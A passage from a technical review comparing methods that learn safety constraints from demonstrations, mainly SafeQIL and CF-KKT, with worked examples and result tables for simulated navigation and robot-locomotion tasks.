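Papadopoulos and Vouros keep the simulator but train only one agent. Their method, SafeQIL, doesn't produce a constraint. It uses 40 demonstrations per task, which a person recorded by steering with a keyboard, and 1 million environment steps, a third as many as VICRL used in the same comparison.

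A network estimates φ(s), the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations and not from the agent's own runs. The agent then trains on a mixed reward:

R = φ(s) · r(s,a) + (1 − φ(s)) · log φ(s).

R is close to the task reward in a familiar state and mostly a penalty in an unfamiliar one. With a task reward of 1, R is 0.89 at φ = 0.9, 0.15 at φ = 0.5 and −1.97 at φ = 0.1.

A large enough reward could still outweigh the penalty, so SafeQIL also limits the long-run value of actions in unfamiliar states to the value of the most similar demonstrated state. (The published formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, presumably by mistake.) The limit is soft, so an agent can still prefer a very rewarding unfamiliar state to a demonstrated one. For example, if the mixed reward implies a value of 10, the limit is 4 and φ is 0.5, training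 settles on a value of 8.

SafeQIL does not account for the reward that demonstrators gave up by avoiding a state. It penalises unfamiliar states whether or not they offer high reward, which is a mild form of over-constraining. High-reward states still matter, because the agent has to visit them in the simulator before φ can fall there.

The tests used four navigation and pushing tasks with three random seeds each. The table gives the reward and then the safety cost per episode. For neural ICRL, it shows the one of two tested settings that had the lower safety cost on every task.

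| Task | No constraint | Neural ICRL | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 27.5; 49 | −0.5; 43 | 21.9; 63 | 5.3; 34 | 11.4; 0 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 58.8; 392 | 8.2; 34 | 26.3; 5 | 27.1; 29 | 24.3; 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5; 299 | −15.8; 146 | −14.1; 35 | −3.8; 70 | 14.1; 0 |
| Push a box | 1.5; 245 | 1.2; 179 | −9.1; 56 | −0.6; 57 | 7.5; 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than an unconstrained agent on every task, by 30% to 92% depending on the task. But its reward was negative on the last two tasks, where it was safer mainly because it didn't do them. No method came close to the human demonstrator, who earned a positive reward at zero cost on every task.

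An ablation on the goal task only weakly supports limiting action values. Without the limit, the average cost was slightly lower, at 29 rather than 34, but varied more between seeds. Removing the penalty for unfamiliar states raised the cost to 45 and cut the reward from 5.3 to 1.1.

More demonstrations didn't reliably help. On the box task, SafeQIL's cost rose from 57 with 40 demonstrations to 100 with 160, and was still 77 with 320. Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest that the demonstrator's habits changed over several days of recording, leading to conflicting actions in similar states. But on the goal task, 160 demonstrations doubled the reward at the same cost. With three seeds, chance may explain part of both results.

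### Optimality conditions and a learned model

Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) infer the constraint from safe demonstrations using CF-KKT, which needs neither a simulator nor examples of violations. The method learns a model of how the system moves by predicting each next state in the demonstrations. It requires near-optimal demonstrators and a known reward with known gradients. The constraint is a network c(s,a) that should be positive where behaviour is forbidden and zero or negative where it is allowed.

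One part of the training objective uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. Suppose a driver holds a steady 30 m/s and the reward rises with speed. Driving slightly faster would pay, so at the optimum something must push back with equal force. The conditions express this as

slope of the reward = λ · slope of c,

where λ is zero unless the driver is exactly at the limit. The reward has a positive slope at 30 m/s, so λ can't be zero and the limit must lie at 30. If the reward peaked at 30 m/s, its slope there would be zero, and the driver's speed would tell us nothing about a limit.

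The exact conditions link each time step to the next through the dynamics. When Zhang and colleagues trained with them, the loss became infinite or undefined on two robots, and the reward collapsed on the other three. They therefore treat each step separately and let the current estimate of c determine λ. This makes training stable but only approximates the conditions.

The KKT part looks only at what demonstrators did. The counterfactual part generates what they might have done instead:

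1. Pick 256 stretches of 24 steps from the demonstrations.
2. Make 64 altered versions of each by adding random noise to the actions.
3. Use the learned model to predict where each version leads, and add up its reward and the estimated value of its final state.
4. Do the same for the original actions, and keep each altered version that scores higher.
5. Train c to be positive, on average, along the versions kept.

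Chou and colleagues made this argument in 2018, using known equations instead of a learned model. If the demonstrator is optimal and the model and the values are exact, every version kept must break the constraint somewhere. One round takes about 390,000 steps, but the model predicts all of them, so they can't damage anything real. The changes to the actions are large, though. In the robot tests, the noise pushed at least 62% of the altered actions to the limits of the controls.

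Training c on the average of a stretch can also lead it to mark safe steps as forbidden. On HalfCheetah, none of the selected stretches broke the position limit at the first step, but 83% were beyond it by the last. The learned model was still good enough for the selection to work well. On the five test robots, 92% to 100% of the selected stretches contained a real violation, and 75% to 100% of their individual states were violations.

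Zhang and colleagues tested each part alone. They measured how well c ranks forbidden states above allowed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also compared the share of recorded steps that c allows with the share that the true constraint allows.

| Training signal | Ranking | Average error in the share allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals only | 0.78 | 53 points |
| KKT conditions only | 0.56 | 23 points |
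| Both | 0.75 | 12 points |

With counterfactuals alone, c ranked states well but rejected every recorded step, so an agent had nothing to learn from. With the KKT conditions alone, it usually allowed too much. Each part offsets the other's error, but the ranking score with both was only about 0.6 on two of the five robots. The 0.99 on HalfCheetah was easy to reach because the rule there forbids positions behind −3. Any c that rises as the robot moves backwards ranks the states perfectly, even if it puts the boundary in the wrong place.

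The next table compares agents trained with the constraints from CF-KKT and ICSDICE. It gives the average number of violating steps per 1,000-step episode, over ten seeds.

| Robot and limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, running speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker, running speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

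CF-KKT had fewer violations on all five, by 35% to 97%, and one run took only five to ten minutes on one graphics processor. On the mazes, its map's overlap with the true forbidden regions was 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE. Each method marked 15% of the maze as forbidden, which makes the comparison even but limits the highest possible score on mazes where the true share differs.

Zhang and colleagues learned the constraint from safe demonstrations only, but trained the agents on the 200,000 steps from less careful agents, after removing the steps that c rejected. They kept this procedure to make the comparison with ICSDICE fair. These results therefore don't show that safe data is enough to train a safe agent. A designer with only safe recordings would have to train the agent in the learned model or in a simulator.

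The method also depends heavily on the reward formula. Replacing the formula with a network that predicted only reward values raised violations from 15 to 89 on Ant with the joint limit, and from 54 to 134 on HalfCheetah. Training the network to match the reward's gradients as well lowered these to 67 and 51, but that requires the true gradients, which a designer has only if the formula is known.

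### Where more reward was available

Without a simulator, evidence that the demonstrators gave up reward has to come from recordings or from a model. In the example with two bridges, suppose the second data set contains no crossings of the lower bridge. No weighting of the remaining routes can average more than 9, so ICSDICE finds no superior distribution and can't infer that the lion is there. If a model is trained only on crossings of the upper bridge, its prediction of where the lower one leads is a guess.

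If the guess is too optimistic, the method can infer a ban that doesn't exist. Suppose walkers go round a muddy field because crossing it is slow. No recording enters the field, so the model extrapolates from firm ground, and the field looks like a shortcut that every walker avoided. CF-KKT would mark it as forbidden. The false ban hardly matters to another walker, but it would keep a tracked vehicle off a good route. If the guess is too pessimistic, the method can miss a real ban, because walkers already seem to have a reason to avoid a forbidden shortcut that the model predicts is slow to cross. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence on the model away from the demonstrations as a limitation of their method.

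Some rules don't reduce the reward demonstrators can earn. On an empty road with two identical lanes, for example, keeping left earns as much as keeping right. If ten drivers all keep left, the maximum-entropy model gives that a probability of about one in a thousand when there is no rule, so the method detects one. ICSDICE and the counterfactuals in CF-KKT miss this rule because they look for behaviour that earns strictly more reward than the demonstrations.
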